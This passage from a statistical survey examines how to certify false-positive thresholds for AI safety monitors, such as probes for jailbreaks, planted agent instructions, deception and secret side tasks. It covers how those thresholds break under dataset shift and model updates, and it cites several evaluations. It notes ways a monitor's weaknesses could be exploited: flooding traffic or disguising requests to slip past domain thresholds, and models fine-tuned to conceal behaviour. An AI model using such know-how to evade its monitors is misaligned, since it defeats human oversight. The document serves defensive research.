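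v(r) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to r − 1

For 500 negatives and a limit of 1%, the formula gives:

| Threshold at | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|
| highest score | 0.7% |
| 2nd highest | 4.0% |
| 3rd highest | 12% |
| 4th highest | 26% |
| 5th highest | 44% |
| 6th highest | 62% |

The second-highest score is therefore the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the claimed limit with 95% confidence. If several negatives tie at the threshold, the rule in step 5 lowers the true rate, so the guarantee still holds.

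Using a stricter threshold lowers recall. A threshold at the second-highest of 500 benign scores has an expected false-positive rate of 2/501, or 0.4%. For the detector with normal scores, recall at that rate is about 26%, compared with 37% at exactly 1%. The loss is smaller with more benign examples. With 5,000, the threshold can be the 39th-highest score, which gives an expected rate of 0.78% and recall of about 34%.

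An operator can also settle for a weaker promise. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate below the limit with high probability and thresholds that do so only on average over possible samples of negatives. If k of the n negatives raise an alarm, the rule for the average version is

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

For 500 negatives and a 1% target, this allows four alarms and puts the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The expected false-positive rate is just under 1%, but the table shows a 44% chance that the operator's threshold has a rate above 1%. In Schirmer and colleagues' tests on wrong solutions to maths problems, the version that controls the average rate caught more of the errors, as expected from its lower threshold. The stronger guarantee is more useful to an operator who sets one threshold and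 keeps it for months.

### The minimum number of negatives

The strictest threshold that the ranked scores can supply is the highest score. It breaks the promise if none of the n negatives falls in the top share α, which has probability (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring this to be at most 5% gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α)

For α = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the minimum is 59 negatives. The next table also gives the minimum for a guarantee that holds on average, which is 1/α − 1.

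| Limit on the false-positive rate | Minimum, 95% confidence | Minimum, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9 |
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

Kaur calculates that ruling out harm rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% takes the same 299, 2,995 and 29,956 test prompts, with no harmful response to any of them. Anthropic's later classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, and establishing a false-positive rate that low takes at least 5,990 harmless conversations.

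With the minimum number of benign examples, the threshold depends on a single score, and the expected false-positive rate is only about a third of the limit. With 299 benign examples and a 1% limit, the detector with normally distributed scores would catch roughly 24% of attacks. The formula also doesn't take positive examples into account, so a certified threshold can have any recall, including zero.

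All of this assumes that the negatives are independent draws from the same distribution as the harmless traffic the detector will run on. Tong and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. A later section covers thresholds set on one dataset and used on another. Even within a single dataset, independence is a problem because it depends on what one counts as an example.

### What one false alarm is counted on

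A detector that scores every token, message or tool call has many chances to raise a false alarm before a task is finished. If a harmless task offers n independent chances and each has probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 5% per chance, the share of harmless tasks with an alarm rises quickly:

| Chances per task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

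The chances are rarely independent, since the same odd phrase may stay in an agent's context for many steps. Without independence, the rate per task can lie anywhere between p and np (or 1, if np is larger). For ten chances at 5%, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks raise all ten alarms and 50% if no task raises more than one. Gao concludes that the rate per row of a dataset does not determine the rate per task, however many rows one collects.

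The unit for counting false alarms, or alarm unit, should be whatever an alarm interrupts or sends to a reviewer. This may be a conversation for a chat service or a whole task for an agent. Schirmer and colleagues count one false alarm per output if any step in it crosses the threshold.

A detector that checks every token can have a much higher false-positive rate per response than per token. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained probes to warn that a model is about to fall into a loop of repeated text. They calculated that flagging about one token in 10,000 at random is enough to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses. At that rate, a response of 4,096 tokens, the longest they allowed, would have a 34% chance of an alarm. A token-level false-positive rate of 0.01% would therefore be too high for many uses.

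The simplest solution is to give each unit the highest score in it and rank the units by those maxima. De Negri and colleagues set their thresholds this way on whole healthy responses, and a 5% limit produced false alarms on 4.5% to 5.6% of the healthy test responses. The alternative is to divide the limit among the chances for a false alarm. With a 1% limit and 20 chances per task, allowing 0.05% per chance keeps the task's false-alarm rate within 1% however the chances depend on each other, but certifying 0.05% takes 5,990 independent negatives instead of the 299 needed for 1%. Using the maxima avoids the larger sample but ties the threshold to task length. If tasks with ten independent chances have a 5% false-alarm rate, tasks with forty would have a 19% rate at the same threshold.

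### Why repeated rows are not independent examples

Suppose a developer runs 30 harmless tasks ten times each and collects 300 scores. If the score depends mostly on the task, the ten runs of each task are nearly copies of one another, and the data contain little more than 30 independent examples. That is enough for a false-positive limit of 10%, not the 1% that 300 independent examples would support.

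Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of rows per task and ρ is the correlation between rows of the same task. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives an effective sample size. For the 300 rows, this is 300 / 5.5, or about 55, if ρ is 0.5, and 158 if ρ is 0.1. Kaur warns against putting these effective sizes into the exact interval, whose formula assumes a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modeling the dependence instead. For setting a threshold, it is easier to take the maximum score from each task and count tasks.

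The effect is large in ordinary evaluations of language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, computed standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions. Miller adds that pooling several answers to the same question has the same flaw. Repeated answers make the score on that question more precise, but they can't replace additional questions.

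Published results do not always make clear what they count. Kaur discusses the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The exact interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. However, the developers sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and a user receives only one. The rate per response cannot be calculated because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Kaur also notes that when a human attacker tries a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last reply, the whole campaign is one trial. A hundred harmless messages from one conversation would also count as one trial.

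### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

Gao applied these rules to detectors on four benchmarks, and none qualified as an alarm. To qualify, a detector needed a threshold certified with 95% confidence for false-positive limits of 5% and 10%, a false-positive rate on the test data within the limit, and the 80% recall mentioned earlier.

| Benchmark | What the detector predicts | Alarm unit | Independent negatives for the threshold |
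|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | whether a prompt is high-stakes | prompt | 69 |
| Refusals | whether a small Llama model will refuse | request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | security case with ten attempts | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail its task | task template | 23 |

On each benchmark, Gao compared a detector that used the visible text, a probe on activations, and a combination of both. The text detector for high-stakes inputs used word features. For the other three benchmarks, it also used predictions from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes it a fairly demanding comparison. Gao fixed the detectors and thresholds before scoring the test data, but had already seen earlier results on the first two benchmarks. The AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench tests were new, and Gao fixed their protocol in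 advance.

AgentDojo has the most complicated unit to count. An agent based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted each of 119 test cases ten times. The detector read the activations just after the agent received a tool result with a planted instruction, before the agent acted on it. Of the 1,190 attempts, 1,165 finished and 602 reached that point, across 82 cases. To count false alarms, Gao took the highest score among each case's safe attempts, and to count detections, the highest among its unsafe attempts. Of the 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt, 38 had an unsafe one, and 31 had both.

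The next table gives the actual false-positive rate and recall on the test data at each setting.

| Benchmark and detector | AUROC | FPR / recall, 5% setting | FPR / recall, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text | 0.940 | 0.3% / 38% | 5.0% / 67% |
| High-stakes, activations | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| High-stakes, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% / 64% | 2.3% / 74% |
| Refusals, text | 0.899 | 4.7% / 61% | 11.8% / 74% |
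| Refusals, activations | 0.934 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% / 72% | 9.1% / 78% |
| AgentDojo, text | 0.786 | 2.7% / 5% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations at last token | 0.803 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% / 3% | 20.0% / 58% |
| AgentDojo, mean activations | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 11% |

The last row is the detector mentioned at the beginning. Its AUROC and recall differ partly because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts, while recall and the false-positive rate are per case. A safe attempt with an unusually high score has little effect on a ranking of 602 attempts, but it sets the score of its whole case and can raise the threshold. The detector caught none of the 38 cases, and the exact interval for that result excludes a recall above about 9%.

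### Too few negatives, a poor tail, or different data

The ST-WebAgentBench test had too few independent negatives, so it failed before recall was considered. The activation probe had an AUROC of 0.874 and the test data contained 2,237 rows, but only 23 independent task templates were available as negatives for setting the threshold. Supporting a 5% limit on the false-positive rate requires 59 templates, and a 10% limit requires 29. Even a threshold set at the highest of the 23 scores would have had a 31% chance of exceeding a 5% false-positive rate and a 9% chance of exceeding a 10% rate. Gao therefore set no threshold, and rightly does not report the resulting false-positive rate of zero as a success, since the detector never raises an alarm.

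The refusal benchmark had plenty of negatives, and the activation probe's actual false-positive rates stayed within both limits. The probe's problem was that too many refusals scored below the highest-scoring harmless requests. Even without the safety margin, a threshold set at a 5% false-positive rate would have caught only 75% of refusals. The margin did matter at 10%, where the uncertified threshold reached 81% recall but had an actual false-positive rate of 11.4%. Retraining the probe for low false-positive rates, as described earlier, also lifted recall just above 80% at the 10% setting.

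Gao puts the high-stakes benchmark in the same group, but a shortage of negatives explains the results at least as well. With 69 negatives, the 5% threshold had to be the highest score and the 10% threshold the third-highest, so the combined detector's actual false-positive rates were only 0.7% and 2.3%. If the scores are normal with unequal variances, those two operating points imply a recall of about 80% at an actual false-positive rate of 5% and 86% at 10%. A few hundred more negatives might have let the detector pass.

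On AgentDojo, the activation probe's false-positive rate rose above the expected limit when the data changed. For the 10% setting, the threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, which should keep the rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. On the test data, 14 of 75 cases raised a false alarm, or 18.7%, with an exact interval of 10.6% to 29.3%. If both sets of cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, even after accounting for chance variation in the threshold. The two sets used different user tasks and evidently differed in a way that affected the scores, so setting the threshold on more negatives of the original kind would not have prevented this.

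The detectors also separated the classes poorly on AgentDojo. At the 5% setting, the text detector and both activation detectors each caught at most 2 of the 38 cases. Adding activations to the text did not help here, but on the refusal benchmark it raised the share of cases caught by about 11 percentage points over text alone at the same setting.

### How far the audit's results reach

The choice of ten attempts as one unit had a strong influence on the AgentDojo results. Gao repeated the analysis afterwards with fewer attempts per case and a newly set threshold each time. For the text detector, the results were:

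| Attempts per case | Cases with a safe / unsafe attempt | FPR / recall, 5% setting | FPR / recall, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 / 14 | 0% / 36% | 9% / 64% |
| 3 | 55 / 31 | 4% / 19% | 13% / 74% |
| 5 | 66 / 33 | 2% / 9% | 12% / 67% |
| 10 | 75 / 38 | 3% / 5% | 20% / 58% |

Each extra attempt is another chance for a safe run to score highly, so the threshold tends to rise and recall at a 5% false-positive rate falls. The first row applies to operators whose agent tries each task once, but its 36% recall is 5 cases out of 14. Other choices of the single attempt gave recall as low as 5%, and six of the ten choices left too few negatives to set a threshold at a 5% false-positive rate. The counting is also unusual in the 31 mixed cases, where the agent carried out the attack in some attempts but not others. An alarm on a safe attempt in these cases counts as a false alarm, although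 many operators would welcome it.

The refusal data had a different flaw, because 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set. Gao repeated the analysis on the other 762, and the combined detector had recalls of 71% and 77% at the two settings, so the overlap doesn't explain the result.

The AgentDojo test had only 38 positive cases, which limits how precisely it could measure recall. The detector caught 2 of them, and the exact confidence interval for its recall, 0.6% to 18%, is clearly below the required 80%. A good result would have been harder to establish. A detector that caught 31 would have met the requirement with 82% recall, but its interval would have run from about 66% to 92%, which includes values well below 80%.

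Both new tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo covered one type of attack, and ST-WebAgentBench covered one business application. Gao did not measure how much harm a false alarm or a missed attack would cause, so the 80% requirement is a convention of the project. The four benchmarks are not a random sample of detection tasks, and Gao does not use them to estimate how often activation detectors fail.

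## Whether a threshold holds on another dataset

A threshold for a 5% false-positive rate (FPR) is the score that 5% of one set of negatives exceed. If the negatives in another dataset tend to score higher, more than 5% of them will exceed it, even if the detector separates the two classes equally well there. Setting the threshold on more negatives of the original kind would not prevent this, as Gao's AgentDojo test showed.

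### How a shift in scores changes the error rates

Suppose the negatives used for threshold setting have standard normal scores, so a 5% FPR requires a threshold of 1.645. In a new dataset every score, positive or negative, is higher by δ, perhaps because the prompts are longer or in another language. For an intended rate of α, the actual rate is now

FPR = 1 − Φ(z_α − δ)

If the negatives' mean score rises by 0.7 standard deviations, the false-positive rate at the same threshold rises from 5% to 1 − Φ(0.945) = 17%. The next table also covers a fall in the mean and an increase in spread with the mean unchanged.

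| Intended FPR | Scores 0.7 higher | Scores 0.7 lower | Negatives' standard deviation 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 5.2% | 0.12% | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 0.008% | 0.87% |

The upward shift multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by about three and a 0.1% rate by about eight, so the relative increase is largest at strict thresholds.

AUROC within the new dataset stays the same, but recall changes. If the positives' mean is 2 above the negatives', recall at the old threshold rises from 64% to 85% after the upward shift, so the detector would look better in a test that reported only recall. After the downward shift, recall falls to 37%, and an operator who watched only for false alarms would not notice the drop.

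### What pooled AUROC reveals

AUROC on pooled data compares texts across datasets as well as within them. It is a weighted average over every combination of datasets:

pooled AUROC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ qⱼ Aᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of all positives that come from dataset i, qⱼ is the share of all negatives that come from dataset j, and Aᵢⱼ is the probability that a positive from i scores higher than a negative from j. Per-dataset AUROCs cover only the terms where i = j. The next table shows what they leave out for two datasets of equal size when all scores in the second are higher by a fixed amount.

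| Shift between datasets | AUROC within each | Positives from first, negatives from second | Pooled AUROC | FPR on second at first's 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 64% |

Pooled AUROC drops noticeably under the large shift but barely changes under the smaller one, even though the smaller shift more than triples the false alarms. At the smaller shift, positives from the second dataset outscore negatives from the first more often than before, which offsets about half of the loss in the other cross-comparison. The third column is therefore a better warning sign than the pooled figure. The most direct check is still to apply one threshold to both datasets and count the false alarms.

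### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues checked this for their four internal detectors and the perplexity baseline. They set each threshold to give a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the false-positive rate on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. The table gives the ToxicChat rates.

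| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Logistic probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Each threshold was set using only 200 prompts, so chance could plausibly raise a rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates are higher. If scores were normally distributed and kept the same spread, MTK's rates would correspond to scores shifting upward by 0.45 to 1.04 standard deviations.

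The result was similar on WildChat, a second collection of real users' prompts, where 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%. Removing prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference. The small number of Dolly prompts did not explain the high rates either. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

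Part of the explanation may be that Dolly also supplied 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts for MTK and the logistic probe. The prompts used to set the threshold were different ones, but they came from the same collection, and they scored lower than real users' prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and still raised false alarms on 12% to 17% of ToxicChat.

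A test on held-out Dolly prompts would not have revealed any of this. On those prompts, MTK's false-positive rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5%, and its recall on one family of attacks was 93%, near the 95% its developers had reported.

Setting the thresholds on ToxicChat instead brought the false-positive rates close to 5% again, at a considerable cost in recall. For the logistic probe, with recall averaged over the twelve attack families, the figures were:

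| Model | FPR, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Recall, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95% | 4.0% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 77% | 2.8% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 77% | about 5% | 40% |

MTK's recall on Llama-2 fell from 97% to 57%. The higher figures had depended on flagging an eighth to a quarter of harmless prompts, so they did not measure these detectors' recall at a 5% FPR on real traffic. Resetting the threshold raised recall only for HiddenDetect on Mistral, from 4% to 9%, because its Dolly threshold had been too strict.

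Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, but two collections of real traffic can still differ substantially. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set thresholds for seven detectors at a 1% FPR on 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. On prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6%. With 10,000 prompts, a 1% rate has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points, so the collections must differ. The WildChat prompts were 46% English and the LMSYS prompts 79%, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal information. Karne does not test which difference raised the flag rates.

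Thresholds set to flag 1% of LMSYS flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat, and recall was lower. Karne had 344 harmful requests that a Gemma model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. At the thresholds set on WildChat, an attention probe caught 85 of them and a linear probe caught 74. At the thresholds set on LMSYS, the probes caught 16 and 18.

### Harmless requests on the same topic

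Resetting a threshold corrects a shift that affects both classes equally, but the examples in a new dataset can also be harder to rank correctly. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested this with 70 pairs of requests on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. For example, a request to adapt a malicious program to attack someone uses much the same vocabulary as a request to analyse it during an authorised investigation.

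Schwarz fitted a difference-in-means direction for each of five models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz set the threshold so that 95% of another 100 harmful requests scored above it, which targets recall rather than a false-positive rate. The "broad" test used other plainly harmful requests and the safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, which sound dangerous.

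| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Pairs in the right order | FPR, XSTest | FPR, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 0% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 1.2% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 0% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 0.4% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 0% | 69% |

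XSTest consists of hard negatives, but the false-positive rate was low there and higher on the matched requests. The term "hard negatives" covers too wide a range of requests for the rate on one set to predict the rate on another.

On Llama, the scores also ranked requests more accurately within matched pairs than across them. The harmful request outscored its own partner in 83% of pairs but outscored a randomly chosen harmless request only 70% of the time. Each topic behaves like a small dataset with its own shift in scores, and a single threshold has to work for all of them.

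When Schwarz chose new thresholds on some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33%. Other classifiers trained on the original data made the opposite error, blocking at most 21% of the harmless matched requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs reduced the average error on held-out pairs to between 4% and 11% for the three models tested. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the original training examples had not taught it to the classifiers. Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs did about as well, so the improvement is not specific to activations.

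Language models wrote the pairs, and the study doesn't estimate how common such requests are in real traffic. If they made up even 1% of harmless traffic, a detector that flagged nearly all of them would use almost all of a 1% false-alarm budget on them.

Changing only the templates and formats of harmless texts can also greatly increase the false-positive rate. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a detector based on text similarity rather than activations. At its chosen threshold, the detector flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models. By the 3/n rule, its false-positive rate on more data of the same kind would be below about 1.6%. On replies with new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%). An earlier test that reused the original templates had also produced no false alarms, so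 a random split of the original data would not have revealed the problem.

### Which negatives the rate is counted on

Papers sometimes set a threshold on one kind of negative and compute AUROC on another. The two published numbers can then be incompatible. Recall never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so a detector with recall R at a rate of α has at least that recall at every higher rate, and

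AUROC ≥ R · (1 − α)

A recall of 97% at 1% FPR implies an AUROC of at least 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.96. If a paper reports 97% recall at 1% FPR and an AUROC of 0.94, the two figures cannot have been computed on the same positives and negatives. Averaging over datasets doesn't remove the conflict, because the inequality holds for each dataset and so for the means.

Research on deception probes is particularly prone to this mismatch. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their probe had a recall of at least 96% at 1% FPR. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt that probe at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained it on true and false statements that followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary answers to instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

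Recall at such a threshold supports the claim that the probe catches most lies in the test while rarely flagging ordinary answers. It is little evidence of how often the probe flags honest answers from a model that has a reason to lie. AUROC against honest answers in the same scenario addresses that case, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms the probe raises on ordinary traffic. A paper could usefully report both metrics if it names the negatives used for each.

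The threshold also depends on whether the percentile is taken over tokens or answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published recall only by following the released code, which took the 99th percentile over all individual tokens. This apparently differs from the described method, which averages the scores in each answer and then takes the percentile over answers. Using the described method reduced recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The drop is surprising, because averages usually vary less than individual token scores, which would lower the threshold and raise recall. Perhaps the highest-scoring answers were short, so they contributed few tokens to the pool but each counted as a full answer.

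Cooney and colleagues then fine-tuned models to conceal a behaviour, such as inventing citations, and compared their false denials with honest answers to similar questions. The rebuilt probe had an AUROC of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and the true-negative rate) of 0.52. A second probe, which reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied, had the same AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65. Both thresholds were set to target a 1% FPR on Alpaca.

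The second probe's threshold may be the one that failed to transfer, even though that probe has the higher balanced accuracy. With normally distributed scores of equal variance and an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that kept a 1% false-positive rate would give a recall of about 9% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54, close to the first probe's result. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 would require a false-positive rate of at least about 13%. These are rough calculations from summary figures over several models, but they show why balanced accuracy can't replace the actual false-positive rate.

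A threshold can also come from the same negatives used to count false alarms. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on agents that secretly pursue a side task. To compare recall at 1% FPR, they set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the negative steps in the test set. By this measure, the best probe caught more harmful steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. Setting thresholds this way is fair for comparing detectors on one ROC curve, but it doesn't test whether an operator could have chosen the threshold in advance. The 1% rate is also per step, not per task. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be a challenge in realistic deployments.

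### When the model changes

When a developer updates a model, a detector that reads the model's activations receives different input, even if users send the same prompts. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on a stronger model's outputs.

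The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's own direction, so part of the rotation may not have affected the scores.

The error rates at a fixed threshold were less stable. Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, using logistic regression's default threshold of a probability of one half. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the reasoning models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. On the base models, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, so an evaluation with only such negatives would have missed the problem.

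A second threshold, chosen to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The default threshold of zero caught 59% to 81% of them, so the XSTest threshold must have been above zero. Tsatsos attributes the drop from 90% to the OR-Bench prompts' lower scores, but overfitting probably contributed too. The probes used for OR-Bench had trained on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe tends to give its own training examples unusually extreme scores. Setting the threshold on held-out XSTest prompts would separate the two causes.

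Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found larger losses in ranking. Duan froze linear probes for four concepts and tested them after up to twelve updates to two models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Some updates used forms of quantization, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and the others used LoRA, which fine-tunes the model with small sets of added weights.

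Quantization barely affected the probes, with median AUROC changes between −0.002 and −0.006. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Merging the added weights into the model made no difference, so the change in the weights caused the damage rather than the way the operator served the model. Over all updates, the median changes were:

| Concept | AUROC | Recall at 5% FPR | Recall at 1% FPR |
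|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | −0.024 | −9 points | −10 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | −7 points | −12 points |
| Personal information | −0.089 | −14 points | −7 points |
| Requests to refuse | −0.005 | −2 points | −3 points |

The probe for high-stakes situations lost less than a sixth as much AUROC as the probe for personal information, but it lost more recall at 1% FPR. Each test set had at most 300 texts, about half of them negative, so a 1% rate allowed only one false alarm, which makes the last column noisy. Recall at a stated FPR also assumes a threshold chosen for the updated model. An operator who kept the old threshold could lose more recall, or get more false alarms, than these figures indicate.

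The two studies probe different concepts, models and tokens, so it is unclear why only one found stable AUROCs. Neither supports keeping a threshold after fine-tuning without retesting it.

### Resetting the threshold on current traffic

Setting the threshold again on recent traffic is the simplest remedy for a shift. It hardly needs labels if attacks are rare. If the operator chooses a threshold that flags a share α of all traffic, the false-positive rate is

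FPR = (α − π · recall) / (1 − π)

where π is the base rate. For α = 1%, a recall of 50% and one attack in 10,000 requests, this gives 0.995%, so the hidden attacks make almost no difference. If 1% of requests were attacks, the rate would be 0.5%. Unlabelled attacks therefore make the threshold too strict rather than too loose. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the service. If attacks made up 2% of traffic and outscored everything else, a threshold that flagged 1% of traffic would miss half of them.

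After a model update, the operator can run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold to the new quantile of their scores. This restores the false-positive rate but not the ranking. If the ranking has deteriorated, the probe needs repair. Duan runs unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or reached 0.70. The average recoveries were much better than that minimum. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Because the criterion was AUROC, the operator would still have to check the threshold.

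Changing the score can also make it less sensitive to context. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" to the transcript, score it once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and use the difference. Anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out. In principle this should help a threshold transfer to another dataset, but the thresholds were set on the test data, so the results don't show whether it does.

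### Separate thresholds for each domain

An operator who knows that traffic comes from distinct domains can set a threshold for each. Suppose two domains have equal traffic, the mean score of positives is 2 higher than that of negatives in each, and all scores in the second domain are higher by 0.7. A single threshold with an overall FPR of 5% has an FPR of 1.8% in the first domain and 8.2% in the second. Recall is 46% in the first and 73% in the second, an average of 60%. Separate thresholds give a 5% FPR and 64% recall in both.

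Setting a separate threshold for each domain requires more data, because each domain needs at least 299 independent negatives to certify a 1% false-positive limit with 95% confidence. To have 95% confidence that all of ten domains meet the limit, a simple method is to allow a 0.5% chance of failure for each, which raises the minimum to 528 negatives per domain, or 5,280 in total. The system must also recognise the domain of each request, which users can influence. If technical documentation has a high threshold, for example, an attacker can disguise a request as documentation.

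Whether separate thresholds are worthwhile depends on how much the domains differ. *Gate AI* (2026) proposes finding the threshold each data source would need for the same target false-positive rate, then reporting the standard deviation of the differences between these thresholds and the shared one. A small spread suggests that one threshold is enough. But the spread is in units of the score, so even a small one can mean large differences in false-positive rate if many harmless texts score close to the threshold. Thresholds for small sources also vary by chance. Each source's false-positive rate at the shared threshold, with a confidence interval, is easier to interpret.

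### Repeated checks

Traffic keeps changing after the operator resets the threshold, so the operator needs to repeat the measurement. For a detector with a 1% FPR, one could score 1,000 recent harmless texts each week and investigate if 16 or more raise an alarm. If the rate is still 1%, the count reaches 16 in about 5% of weeks. If the rate has doubled to 2%, it does so in about 85% of weeks. A 0.1% limit needs about 10,000 texts for similar sensitivity.

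Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by these predictions found up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler methods did. The predictions can set the order of the checks, but Duan stresses that they can't replace the checks.

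Operators can test recall by keeping a fixed set of known attacks, grouped by family, and rescoring it after every update to the model or threshold. Counting false alarms does not directly reveal a loss of recall. An unusually low alarm rate can hint at one, since a downward shift in scores reduces both true and false alarms, but attackers may also have become less active.

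## Whether a probe's score can be read as a probability

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that a share p of all texts that score p contain the concept:

P(concept present | score = p) = p, for every p

A probe's raw scores can rarely be read as probabilities, even when they rank texts well. Refitting the scores on labelled examples can make them much better calibrated, but only for texts that resemble those examples and have the same base rate of the concept.

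### Measuring the mismatch

Few texts have exactly the same score, so one groups texts with similar scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its share of positives. Suppose a detector scores 200 texts, 50 of them positive:

| Score range | Texts | Average score | Positives | Share of positives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
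| 0.4–0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 20 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.8–1 | 50 | 0.95 | 37 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

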